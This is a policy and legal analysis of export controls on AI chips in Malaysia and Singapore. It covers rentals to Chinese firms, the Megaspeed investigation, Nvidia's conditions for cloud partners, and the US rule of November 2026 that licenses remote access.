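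The ministry probably could not ban rentals by issuing another directive. The 2025 directive relies on the strategic trade controller's powers to deal with strategic items, unlisted items and restricted activities, and to issue directives on export screening. Requiring companies to seek permission before renting servers to ordinary foreign customers would go well beyond export screening and would probably need new legislation. Adding the chips to the Strategic Items List would not be enough, because the permit requirement for listed goods also applies only to export, transshipment and transit.

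### Model files that leave by network or on disk

A Chinese firm that trains a model on rented servers needs to bring back only the files containing the model's weights, not the servers. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

Malaysian law covers this kind of movement. Under the secretariat's guideline, emailing strategic technology to somebody abroad is an export, even if the email goes through a local server. So is carrying a device that contains such technology out of the country, even if the traveller does not intend to share it. The bill applies to people of any nationality who transmit strategic technology using equipment in Malaysia. An engineer in Shanghai who downloaded it from Johor could therefore break Malaysian law without visiting the country.

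These rules require a permit for strategic technology, but nothing suggests that Malaysia's list of such technology includes the weights of ordinary AI models. That list reflects international agreements, and the United States acted unilaterally when it controlled weights in its Diffusion Rule. The directive does not cover the files either. A portable drive contains no advanced AI chip, so it is not on the directive's list.

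Even if Malaysia listed model weights, many could still be exempt. The guideline exempts technology and software made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", so a Chinese developer that published its weights for anyone to copy might not need a permit. Weights that it kept private or released under a restrictive licence would not qualify.

The Act could require notice for some files even though the directive does not mention them. Its catch-all clause covers unlisted "items", which include technology. If the tenant had trained a model to help design missile warheads and wanted to send it abroad, it would have to notify the authorities 30 days in advance. The model's purpose would trigger this duty, whether or not the tenant had used Nvidia chips.

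Singapore's strategic goods law would not apply if the files went straight from Johor to China. If the tenant first copied them to a computer in Singapore and downloaded them from there, that could count as a transmission, because the law's definition includes cases where the sender and recipient are the same person. But the law would cover the files only if they were on Singapore's list of strategic goods or had a link to weapons of mass destruction.

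Chinese companies can also carry their data to the chips by hand. In 2025 journalists reported that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives of training data into Malaysia. The Malaysian export controls described here do not apply to data entering the country. Taking the drives back out would raise the same questions as a download. Singapore's fraud law would apply only if somebody had lied to obtain the servers.

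### Chinese tenants in Malaysia

Teoh reports that Malaysian regulations do not require data centres to disclose their end users. This makes it hard to check the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. An eight-chip H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so the 1,000 servers in the example would use about 10 megawatts, or about 1.4% of the 700 megawatts that the estimate implies.

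Malaysia's data centres also run ordinary cloud services for social media and online shopping, so the estimate does not mean that Chinese companies rent half of the country's AI chips. "The Chinese market" is also a loose term that might include a Chinese company serving customers in Indonesia. Still, demand for AI computing is clearly part of the business. Chinese companies could not import the best chips directly and reportedly turned to leasing them in Southeast Asia (Mustaffa, 2026, *Sudden chill amid a boom*).

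The real user of the chips can be hard to identify. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba in a Johor data centre. The building belonged to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. If the report is right, a list of the building's direct tenants would include Speedmatrix but not Alibaba, and an official would have to ask about Speedmatrix's customers to find Alibaba. Megaspeed, which owns Speedmatrix, denies allegations that it was used to get around US export controls.

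Johari said in November 2026 that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips. Companies planning new data centres would have to disclose who would run them, where they would be and how many GPUs they would bring in. That would help officials notice missing servers. But Johari did not say that companies would have to name their tenants, and without that information officials could account for every server and still not know that a Chinese company was using them.

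He seems to expect Washington to do most of the checking. After the United States announced its new rule, he told operators to comply and said Malaysia would ask for clarification about data-centre services to third parties. He also said US authorities might need to check deals involving non-US customers more thoroughly, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

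### Nvidia's conditions for cloud partners

Nvidia's cloud partners, including YTL, must give it some details about their customers that Malaysian regulations do not require. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Nvidia had also more than halved the number of Asian customers cleared to buy its AI chips and introduced tougher vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan.

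In early November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia's sales staff and regional teams reportedly passed on the requirement verbally, and it applied only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report when the news agency AFP asked.

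The effect of such a cap depends on what Nvidia counts. If the cap covered only the 1,000 servers in Johor, the company could rent 490 of them to Chinese firms. If it covered the company's whole business, and the company had 2,000 similar servers elsewhere with no Chinese customers, it could rent all 1,000 in Johor to one Chinese tenant. Counting revenue instead of chips could change the result, because a large tenant may pay less per server. The November report refers to services, while a later account refers to GPUs.

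A company could also try to hide Chinese customers behind a local intermediary. If Alibaba, for example, rented chips through a Malaysian company, the cap would work only if Nvidia identified Alibaba as the real customer. The reported terms do not explain how Nvidia would do that.

By late November, companies that sell Nvidia's chips were reportedly telling cloud providers that they would not supply any GPUs if the providers planned to rent any of the computing power to Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a CNBC report based on two people familiar with the matter. The sellers acted after the US rule took effect, so their condition is evidence of American pressure and only weak evidence about the 2025 measures.

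These private conditions could still make Singapore's fraud law more relevant to rental. If a supplier now asks a buyer in Singapore to confirm that no Chinese company will use the servers, and the buyer confirms it after signing a lease with one, the buyer has made a false representation. In 2024 the same rental could have involved no lie, because a supplier that never asks about Chinese tenants cannot easily be deceived about them. Proof would be easier if the supplier asked in writing, since prosecutors would struggle to establish the exact terms of a cap that a salesperson explained over the phone.

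### The argument over leaving rental open

Malaysia has an economic reason to allow Chinese tenants. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion across 86 projects. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that operators may have signed large electricity contracts with half the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. A ban could leave some operators paying for power they could not sell.

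Renting computing power to a foreign company is ordinary trade, and a host state that banned Chinese tenants to satisfy Washington would be enforcing a unilateral US export control against its own customers.

Supporters of rental can also argue that it is safer for the United States than smuggling. The owner of a server in Johor can end the lease, block an account or let inspectors count the machines. Once a smuggler has delivered the same server to Shenzhen, the buyer may use it for years, and neither Nvidia nor the Malaysian authorities can easily get it back. Nvidia made a related commercial argument in its statement to AFP, saying that US policy encourages cloud providers to build their services on American technology and that America cannot win the AI race unless its infrastructure "wins worldwide".

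The main objection is that rental can defeat the purpose of the export control. Washington restricts the chips because of what Chinese companies can do with them, and a company can train much the same model on a rented server as on one it owns. The objection is strongest for large training runs, because a tenant needs thousands of chips for only a few months, and ending the lease afterwards does not take back the model. It is weaker for a company that needs chips every day to answer users' questions, because cutting off access would interrupt its service immediately.

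The safety argument also assumes that someone monitors the data centres. Malaysian officials do, including through verification visits, according to Teoh, and the investment authority has some records of tenants. But because the regulations do not require data centres to disclose their end users, much of the supervision falls to data-centre owners, who earn money from the tenants, and to suppliers, who may be several contracts removed from those users. An owner can see who pays the bill and how much power the servers use, but may not know what a customer is training, particularly if the customer controls the software and encrypts its data.

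The argument that rental is better than smuggling is persuasive, but it is a weak reason for Malaysia to leave end users undisclosed. The government could require data centres to report their large customers, including those behind intermediaries, without banning any of them. Some Chinese customers might leave because they risk publicity, though keeping the reports to the ministry confidential would reduce that risk. A law requiring these reports could also make it an offence to give the ministry false information about who uses the chips.

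## What did the Megaspeed affair reveal about enforcement in both countries?

The Megaspeed affair showed that none of the governments involved could trace AI servers on its own. Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, reportedly imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. Singapore's police investigated for a year and found too little evidence to charge its former chief executive, Alice Huang. Malaysia's trade minister said his government did not know who was importing AI chips. In November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List because of a risk of diversion, but it has not said publicly that any diversion took place. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and no country is known to have charged it.

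US investigators had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024, but the case became widely known only in late 2026, after reports of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, whom US authorities suspect of being a Chinese spy. China calls the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

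### What Megaspeed bought and where it went

Megaspeed started in Singapore in September 2015 as 7Road International. In March 2023 it took its present name, and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Alice Huang is also known as Huang Le. In November 2023 a newly formed company, Swiftdata, became Megaspeed's sole owner.

*Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimate that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, about twelve times the US$390 million that prosecutors cited in Singapore's server fraud case. Bloomberg described Megaspeed as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business and said it had become Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips.

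At least some of the hardware went to Malaysia. Tan (2026) reports in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, has an office in Iskandar Puteri, Johor, and imported its own servers for use in rented data centres. Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) also mentions data centres in Indonesia. No public figures show how many chips each site received.

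Company records did not reliably show who ran the business. Alice Huang was a director only from March to November 2023, but the US government says she was chief executive at the time of its June 2025 inspection, and Singapore describes her as one of the company's key controllers. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025. The only director on record for Megaspeed and Swiftdata is now Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean whose whereabouts are unclear. When reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm.

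### Shipping chips to China or renting them to Chinese firms

Megaspeed is accused of sending restricted chips to China and, separately, of keeping chips in Southeast Asia and renting them to Chinese companies.

Malaysia's trade ministry began checking for re-exports in response to the shipment allegation, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). No government has published evidence of a specific shipment to China.

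The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran chips for Alibaba. Liang also describes a financial arrangement between Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba company in Singapore. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) mentions billion-dollar prepayments linked to computing rentals, but Radar Digital is a minor outlet and the terms of the deals are not clear.

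The financing matters because a customer that pays far enough in advance can cover the cost of the servers. If Alibaba only rented computing time, Speedmatrix was the buyer. But if Alibaba paid for the servers and controlled their use, US officials could argue that Alibaba was the real buyer. A sale to a Chinese-owned company needed a US licence.

Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. On 12 November 2026 it announced that it had hired a US law firm to inventory its GPUs and verify its compliance. An honest inventory would help test the shipment allegation by revealing any missing machines, but it would not show who had used the rest.

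Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted chips subject to US export restrictions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). In the reported statement, Alibaba did not say whether it had rented chips from Speedmatrix.

### Singapore's findings on Alice Huang

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said on 12 November 2026 that police and customs had begun investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases.

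The companies had exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police needed foreign records to find out whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations.

On 24 June 2025, BIS officers carried out a check at Megaspeed with Alice Huang present. The ministry says Singapore first learned from this check that the United States was interested in her or the company. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and took her passport because she lived in Hong Kong and might otherwise have left.

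In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that she had committed any offence related to the possible false declarations. This finding did not settle whether Megaspeed's servers had reached China, and the police had not investigated her for espionage.

However, they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They issued a stern warning, which is not a conviction, and barred her from returning to Singapore. She got her passport back on 26 February 2026 and left that day. The ministry said the authorities had handled other cases similarly.

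The investigation of Megaspeed and six people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. The ban on Alice Huang's return also makes it harder to question her again, because Singapore would have to let her back in or she would have to agree to an interview abroad.

In the same statement, the ministry complained about limited American help over Supermicro. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) attributes the insufficient evidence to the shortage of foreign information. That is plausible, but the ministry did not explicitly connect the two. It also did not say that Supermicro had supplied Megaspeed, only that the supplier was relevant to its investigations. Better American cooperation might therefore have helped the other server cases more than this one.

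Singapore's approach to Aperia's executives might not work against Megaspeed. Megaspeed openly described itself as an Nvidia cloud partner, so its suppliers may have expected it to rent out its machines. A case based on false destinations needs evidence from abroad, whereas much of the evidence that Aperia resold its servers should be in Singapore.

### The American reply

US officials did not publicly answer Singapore's complaint. When The Straits Times asked about it, the State Department said it had nothing to add, the FBI did not respond, and the Justice Department pointed to its earlier announcement of the arrest of Supermicro's co-founder and two others (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*).

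Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, discussed the case privately with Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, during a visit to Washington on 12 and 13 November. They agreed to keep communicating about Megaspeed, but neither side disclosed what facts they had reviewed or what would happen next.

On 17 November the US Commerce and Justice departments published their own chronology in *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. After the check in Singapore that month, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement did not mention Supermicro or Singapore's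 requests for help.

The two governments' accounts together show that both investigated the same company for about four months before Singapore knew of the American interest. The US departments call the June check an "enforcement action", while Singapore calls it a voluntary verification. The difference matters because BIS has no police powers in Singapore, and a company that refused to cooperate might have faced only commercial consequences.

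The American investigation may also have stalled. The New York Times and Bloomberg reported that Commerce's inquiry stopped after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025. In *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) interprets the joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments as a rebuttal of those reports. The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate information, but did not specify which reports were wrong or deny that Commerce had paused its inquiry.

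Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the U.S. Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed, which the department has paused. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation for the pause. Regulators often step back when prosecutors take over, so the pause would not by itself show that Nvidia had interfered.

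### Malaysia's changing answers

On the same day that Singapore's home affairs ministry spoke, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told reporters that nobody had formally requested an investigation of Speedmatrix. He said Malaysia would cooperate if investigators with a case came to inspect. He doubted that any law applied to chips the company used itself, but said the government would have to look into any restricted re-exports, according to Astro Awani's *Malaysia sedia bekerjasama dalam siasatan Speedmatrix jika terima permohonan rasmi* (2026). His answer implied that Malaysia was not investigating Speedmatrix on its own initiative.

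The next day his ministry was firmer. It denied that it had cleared either company, announced the customs check on re-exports, and said its visits to the data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant had been routine monitoring. AsiaOne reports that the ministry also warned companies not to misrepresent their dealings with government agencies. Somebody had presumably portrayed the visits as official approval, though the ministry named nobody. Malaysiakini pointed out that the ministry did not say what the companies had supposedly been cleared of.

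That same day the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no indication that anyone had exported the chips from Malaysia, according to The Star's *No sign AI chips taken out* (2026). His statement is weak evidence that they stayed, because customs was still checking. Less than three weeks later, Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips". A government that did not know which chips had arrived would have trouble detecting exports.

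Anwar also said that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request about the matter. But the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, then said that the US complaint that prompted the police investigation of April 2025 had come through the trade ministry. *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports both remarks.

They may have meant different things. The American complaint could have been about diversion in general, without naming Megaspeed, and officials can share concerns without making a formal legal request. Singapore's position is harder to reconcile with Anwar's. Its home affairs minister said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia for information about the servers, and the ministry's November statement said it had sought help from "other destination jurisdictions". Perhaps Singapore asked informally, or asked about the servers without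 naming the company. The Malaysian leaders' remarks do not suggest a joint case.

By the end of the month, Johari was criticising Nvidia. In Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026), he said that Malaysia could not enforce its rules effectively unless Nvidia was more open about who buys its chips. He also told data-centre operators to avoid the seven companies on the American list and called "backdoor" deals unacceptable.

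### Seven companies on the Entity List

The US Commerce Department filed the rule adding the seven companies on 23 November 2026. Its reason, quoted by Bot Mutiny, was a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorised users or uses. The department did not say in the rule that diversion had occurred, or identify any chips or sites. Liang describes how most of the companies are related.

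| Company | Country in the rule | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The main company |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Megaspeed's parent |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) | Singapore | Owned by Alibaba; had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix |
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary that rents data-centre space |
| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
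| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Megaspeed subsidiary |

A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides on such listings. It can act on a risk without proving a crime. Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything covered by US export regulations, including spare parts, and officials will presume that they should refuse applications.

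The listing restricts what the companies can receive but does not remove the servers they already have. It can still make those servers harder to run, because other businesses may stay away. In early December DayOne Data Centers ended its relationship with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). This could create a new problem for Malaysia. If a data centre ends Speedmatrix's lease, the company has to move its servers, and Malaysian law does not require a permit to move or sell them within the country.

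American politicians criticised the delay in listing Megaspeed. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, complained publicly before the listing that Commerce had not acted, and Senator Pete Ricketts said afterwards that the department still had to explain "why this took so long". Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing. Reuters reported in June 2026 that Washington was holding back more than 100 other listings to avoid a dispute with Beijing. That may explain much of the delay, but Commerce was still listing companies in October 2025, four months after Nvidia stopped the sales.

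Singapore did not object publicly. On 24 November its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that investigations and talks with the Americans were continuing and that Singapore did not want companies to use it as "a conduit" around US controls.

### What each government could not see

Suppose a supplier's records show that it sold 100 servers to a company in Singapore. Singapore's customs declarations show that all 100 left for Johor, but inspectors find only 80 in the data centre there. Investigators would need to compare the serial numbers in all three sets of records to identify the missing 20, then find out whether they were in China, in a warehouse or in another Malaysian data centre. A Chinese company could still be using the 80 servers in Johor, and investigators could not tell this from the serial numbers.

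Singapore could examine the company's declarations and interview people in the country, but most of the people it wanted to question were abroad. It also could not inspect a data centre in Johor or make an American supplier open its files in the United States. Since the servers never entered the Singapore market, there was little to find in Singapore once they had left.

The data centres were in Malaysia, and its officials had visited some of them, but they had no list of the machines that should have been there. An inspector could see a room full of working servers without knowing which company was using them over the network or whether others had been moved.

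The United States could get sales records from Nvidia, but it needed cooperation abroad to inspect the hardware. The June 2025 check apparently took place at Megaspeed's premises in Singapore, although the servers Singapore was investigating had gone to Malaysia. The joint statement does not mention an inspection of the Malaysian data centres. An interview and documents in Singapore might have shown what Megaspeed claimed to have done with its chips, but not whether the chips were still running in Johor.

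Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026) reports that on 1 December Johari asked Washington to identify the companies and data centres that import AI chips, so that Malaysia could enter them in its own registry and check for later shipments. The United States may not have a complete list either, because earlier shipments to Malaysia generally needed no US licence and servers assembled elsewhere in Asia might never have passed through American customs.

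Malaysia could do part of the work itself by asking each data centre how many AI servers it holds. This should be manageable, since Johari says the country has 117 data centres, of which only about 55 are operating. He may need a new law to make them answer. The count would be most useful alongside American sales records, because it cannot identify servers that were diverted before they reached a data centre.

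## What changed when the United States began to license remote access in November 2026?

Since 19 November 2026, US law has restricted large rentals of AI chips to Chinese companies, even if the chips stay in a country such as Malaysia. A supplier now needs a licence from BIS if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than the computing power of about 760 Nvidia H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore and Malaysia now need a licence too, unless the recipient is American-owned. Neither country has a legal duty to enforce the rule, but the US government has threatened governments that tolerate evasion.

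### What US law allowed before

For almost 18 years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated computing power as a service that its export regulations did not cover. A company had asked whether the regulations applied to cloud computing if the customer received no controlled software or technology. BIS replied in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. On this view, an export happens only when something such as a chip or code crosses a border, and a customer in Shanghai who logs in to a server in Johor receives only the results of a calculation. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US controls did not stop data centres from serving customers in countries to which exporting the chips required a licence.

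Since November 2023, a Chinese-owned company had already needed a licence to buy the chips, wherever its office was. The Diffusion Rule made this part of a worldwide licence requirement. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some companies asked whether the older requirement still applied. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which BIS dated 31 May, confirmed that it did. BIS added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using or servicing their chips.

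In the summer of 2026, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary needed a US licence to buy an H100 server for a data centre in Johor, but it could generally rent the same server from a Malaysian company without one.

BIS had tried once to narrow this gap. In guidance issued on 13 May 2025, it warned that a seller might need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Like the permit rule Malaysia introduced two months later, the warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

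Some members of Congress wanted a broader power. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 export-control law to let the government control foreigners' use of American chips over a network, as well as the movement of the chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), BIS based its November rule on the 2018 law as it stands.

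That choice shaped the rule, under which BIS licenses the supply of chips to a data centre rather than the act of logging in. BIS also considers who will log in there afterwards.

### The licence for chips that will serve Chinese tenants

The rule is 132 pages long and took effect without the usual public consultation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it days after Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. BIS normally writes its own rules, so the push for this one probably came from outside the Commerce Department. The treasury secretary had publicly criticised the department for being slow to act on Megaspeed.

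The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses the term "advanced SI semiconductors" throughout, and never "AI chips". SI stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now write instead of "artificial intelligence" under a presidential order. The term covers the same Nvidia chips as earlier rules.

The main provision is section 744.24, which is new to the export regulations. Suppose a distributor in Singapore wants to sell 200 H100 servers to a data centre in Johor. The distributor needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will give more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including Iran and North Korea.

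The restriction applies to data centres "wherever located" and depends on where the customer has its headquarters, although Johnson describes it as covering data centres in the embargoed countries. A data centre in Virginia still seems to be outside the rule, because a chip that never leaves the United States is not exported.

Under US export regulations, a seller "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, or if it deliberately avoids finding out. BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. The rule also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company that rents through a Malaysian intermediary still counts as a Chinese customer.

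BIS does not require data centres to get this licence for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent thousands of chips in Johor to suggest products to shoppers. The exemption will be hard to check because the same chips could also train a language model, and an operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its tenant is running.

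US export law usually exempts a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply under the rule, so a covered chip stays under control even after a company in Taiwan builds it into a server.

Applicants may still receive a licence, since BIS will review applications case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) adopted the same standard in January for sales of the H200 to buyers in China. The first decisions will matter a great deal, because officials can use a case-by-case policy to approve most requests or almost none.

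### How many chips make 12 million TPP

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them, or 95 servers with eight chips each, to reach the threshold of 12 million TPP. Newer equipment reaches it with far fewer chips, as the table shows. The figures come from the speeds Nvidia publishes for each product.

| Equipment | Approximate TPP | Number needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
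| H100 or H200 chip | 15,800 | 760 |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,000 | 95 |
| GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips | 4.3 million | 3 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, the next generation of rack | 10 million or 14 million | 2 or 1 |

The calculation for the GB300 rack multiplies 1.08 million trillion 4-bit operations a second by four. Nvidia quotes two 4-bit speeds for the Vera Rubin rack, one for training a model and a higher one for running it. If BIS counts the higher speed, a data centre could not rent even one full rack to Chinese companies without a licence.

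A tenant could train a capable model without reaching the threshold. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model underlying R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. A tenant with 759 H100s, just below the limit, could do the same amount of computing in about five months. But leading companies now train with far more computing power than DeepSeek used in 2024, so 759 H100s would be too few for them.

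The limit also applies to capacity, not time. A data centre needs a licence to rent 1,500 H100s to a Chinese company for one month, which is 1,500 chip-months, but not to rent it 700 for a year, which is 8,400.

Ninety-five H100 servers draw about one megawatt, a tiny part of the Malaysian capacity thought to serve the Chinese market. Almost any AI cluster large enough to interest a big Chinese technology company would exceed the threshold.

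### Linked sites, new tenants and existing contracts

An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading its chips over several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between sites as one system. Three connected sites in Johor, each with 300 H100s for Chinese customers, would total 14.2 million TPP. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

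A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators. This could work well for answering users' questions, because each site can run its own copy of a model. It is a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites to do that could make them count as linked.

The rule also covers changes after the chips arrive. For example, a data centre in Johor might buy 1,000 H100 servers in good faith for a customer in Tokyo. If that customer leaves in 2027 and a Chinese company wants all the servers, the data centre needs a US licence before it can accept. The servers do not move, but US regulations count a change in how somebody uses an item as an in-country transfer. The data centre needs the licence even if it bought the servers second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter.

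BIS requires the owner or operator of the data centre, "or other party making the transfer", to apply for the licence. That could cause arguments where several companies share a site. In the Johor arrangement that The New York Times reported, YTL owned the building and Speedmatrix ran the chips for Alibaba. Speedmatrix would be the obvious applicant because it had the chips and the contract, but YTL could also be the operator of the data centre, so each might assume that the other had applied.

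Data centres have 90 days to get a licence for rentals that began before 19 November 2026, or they "face future export restrictions". They must have the licence by then, so a company that applies in December could miss the deadline because BIS is slow. The 1,000-server company could also cut its Chinese tenant back to 94 servers, just under the threshold.

### The licence for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries

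BIS also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which it says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The 12 million threshold does not apply here, so even one server can need a licence, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers.

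The licence requirement does not cover shipments to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the exporter reports them. Oracle can therefore bring H100 servers into its Malaysian data centres without a licence, but a Malaysian company such as YTL cannot, and neither can a Japanese or European operator in the same industrial park. The draft rule that leaked in July 2025 would have let companies from a few dozen friendly countries receive shipments without a licence for at least a few months.

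An American company in Johor still needs a licence to supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese tenants, because the exclusion does not cover renting. For everyone else, both requirements can apply to the same servers.

The new US licence requirement covers sales within Malaysia, which Directive No. 1/2025 did not. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies to transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them, so a data centre in Johor now needs a US licence to sell its used servers to a company in Kuala Lumpur. A reseller also needs one to deliver servers from Singapore to Malaysia. BIS allows 30 days for qualifying goods that were already on their way.

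The licensing requirement also affects companies like Aperia International. Until November 2026, a Singapore reseller could buy H100 servers after satisfying only its supplier, and the fraud case rests on what the reseller told that supplier. Now someone has to tell the US government who will receive the servers, and a licensing officer sees the buyer's name before they ship. A wilful violation of the US export regulations carries up to 20 years in prison.

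### Were earlier rentals already illegal?

The rule has started a dispute about whether earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access were legal. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's assertions on this point in the rule as "significant but contestable". If some of those deployments already broke US law, a licence obtained by February 2027 would not necessarily protect the operators from penalties for them.

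BIS describes the older requirement as covering chips "for" entities headquartered in China, and much may depend on how "for" is read. If a Malaysian company bought 1,000 servers only because Alibaba had agreed to rent all of them for five years, BIS could argue that the servers were for Alibaba from the start and that the Malaysian company merely held title to them.

The operator would answer that it owned the chips and sold a service, which BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 was outside the regulations. It could also point out that BIS calls the new rule, section 744.24, "a logical extension of existing controls", and an agency does not need to extend a control to what the control already covers.

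The operators seem to have the better argument for ordinary rentals. A cloud company that bought chips for its general business and later found a Chinese customer did what the published opinions allowed. Their argument is weaker if the customer chose the equipment, paid for it in advance and had sole use of it, because the rental then looks much like a purchase. The reported prepayments between Alibaba and Speedmatrix would therefore matter, although the terms are unclear and Alibaba denies diverting chips.

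Because of this uncertainty, existing operators take a risk if they apply for a licence to keep a Chinese tenant. They must describe the service in the application, and the description could become evidence about what they did before licensing began. Some may prefer to end the contract quietly.

### Malaysia's response

The Malaysian government told companies to obey the rule but did not make it Malaysian law. Officials notified the operators of 117 data-centre projects, according to the Thai news site Posttoday's *มาเลเซียสั่งดาต้าเซ็นเตอร์ทำตามกฎชิป AI สหรัฐ หวั่นกระทบการลงทุน* (2026). Projects not yet running may still have to buy most of their chips, and will need US licences to do so unless they are American-owned.

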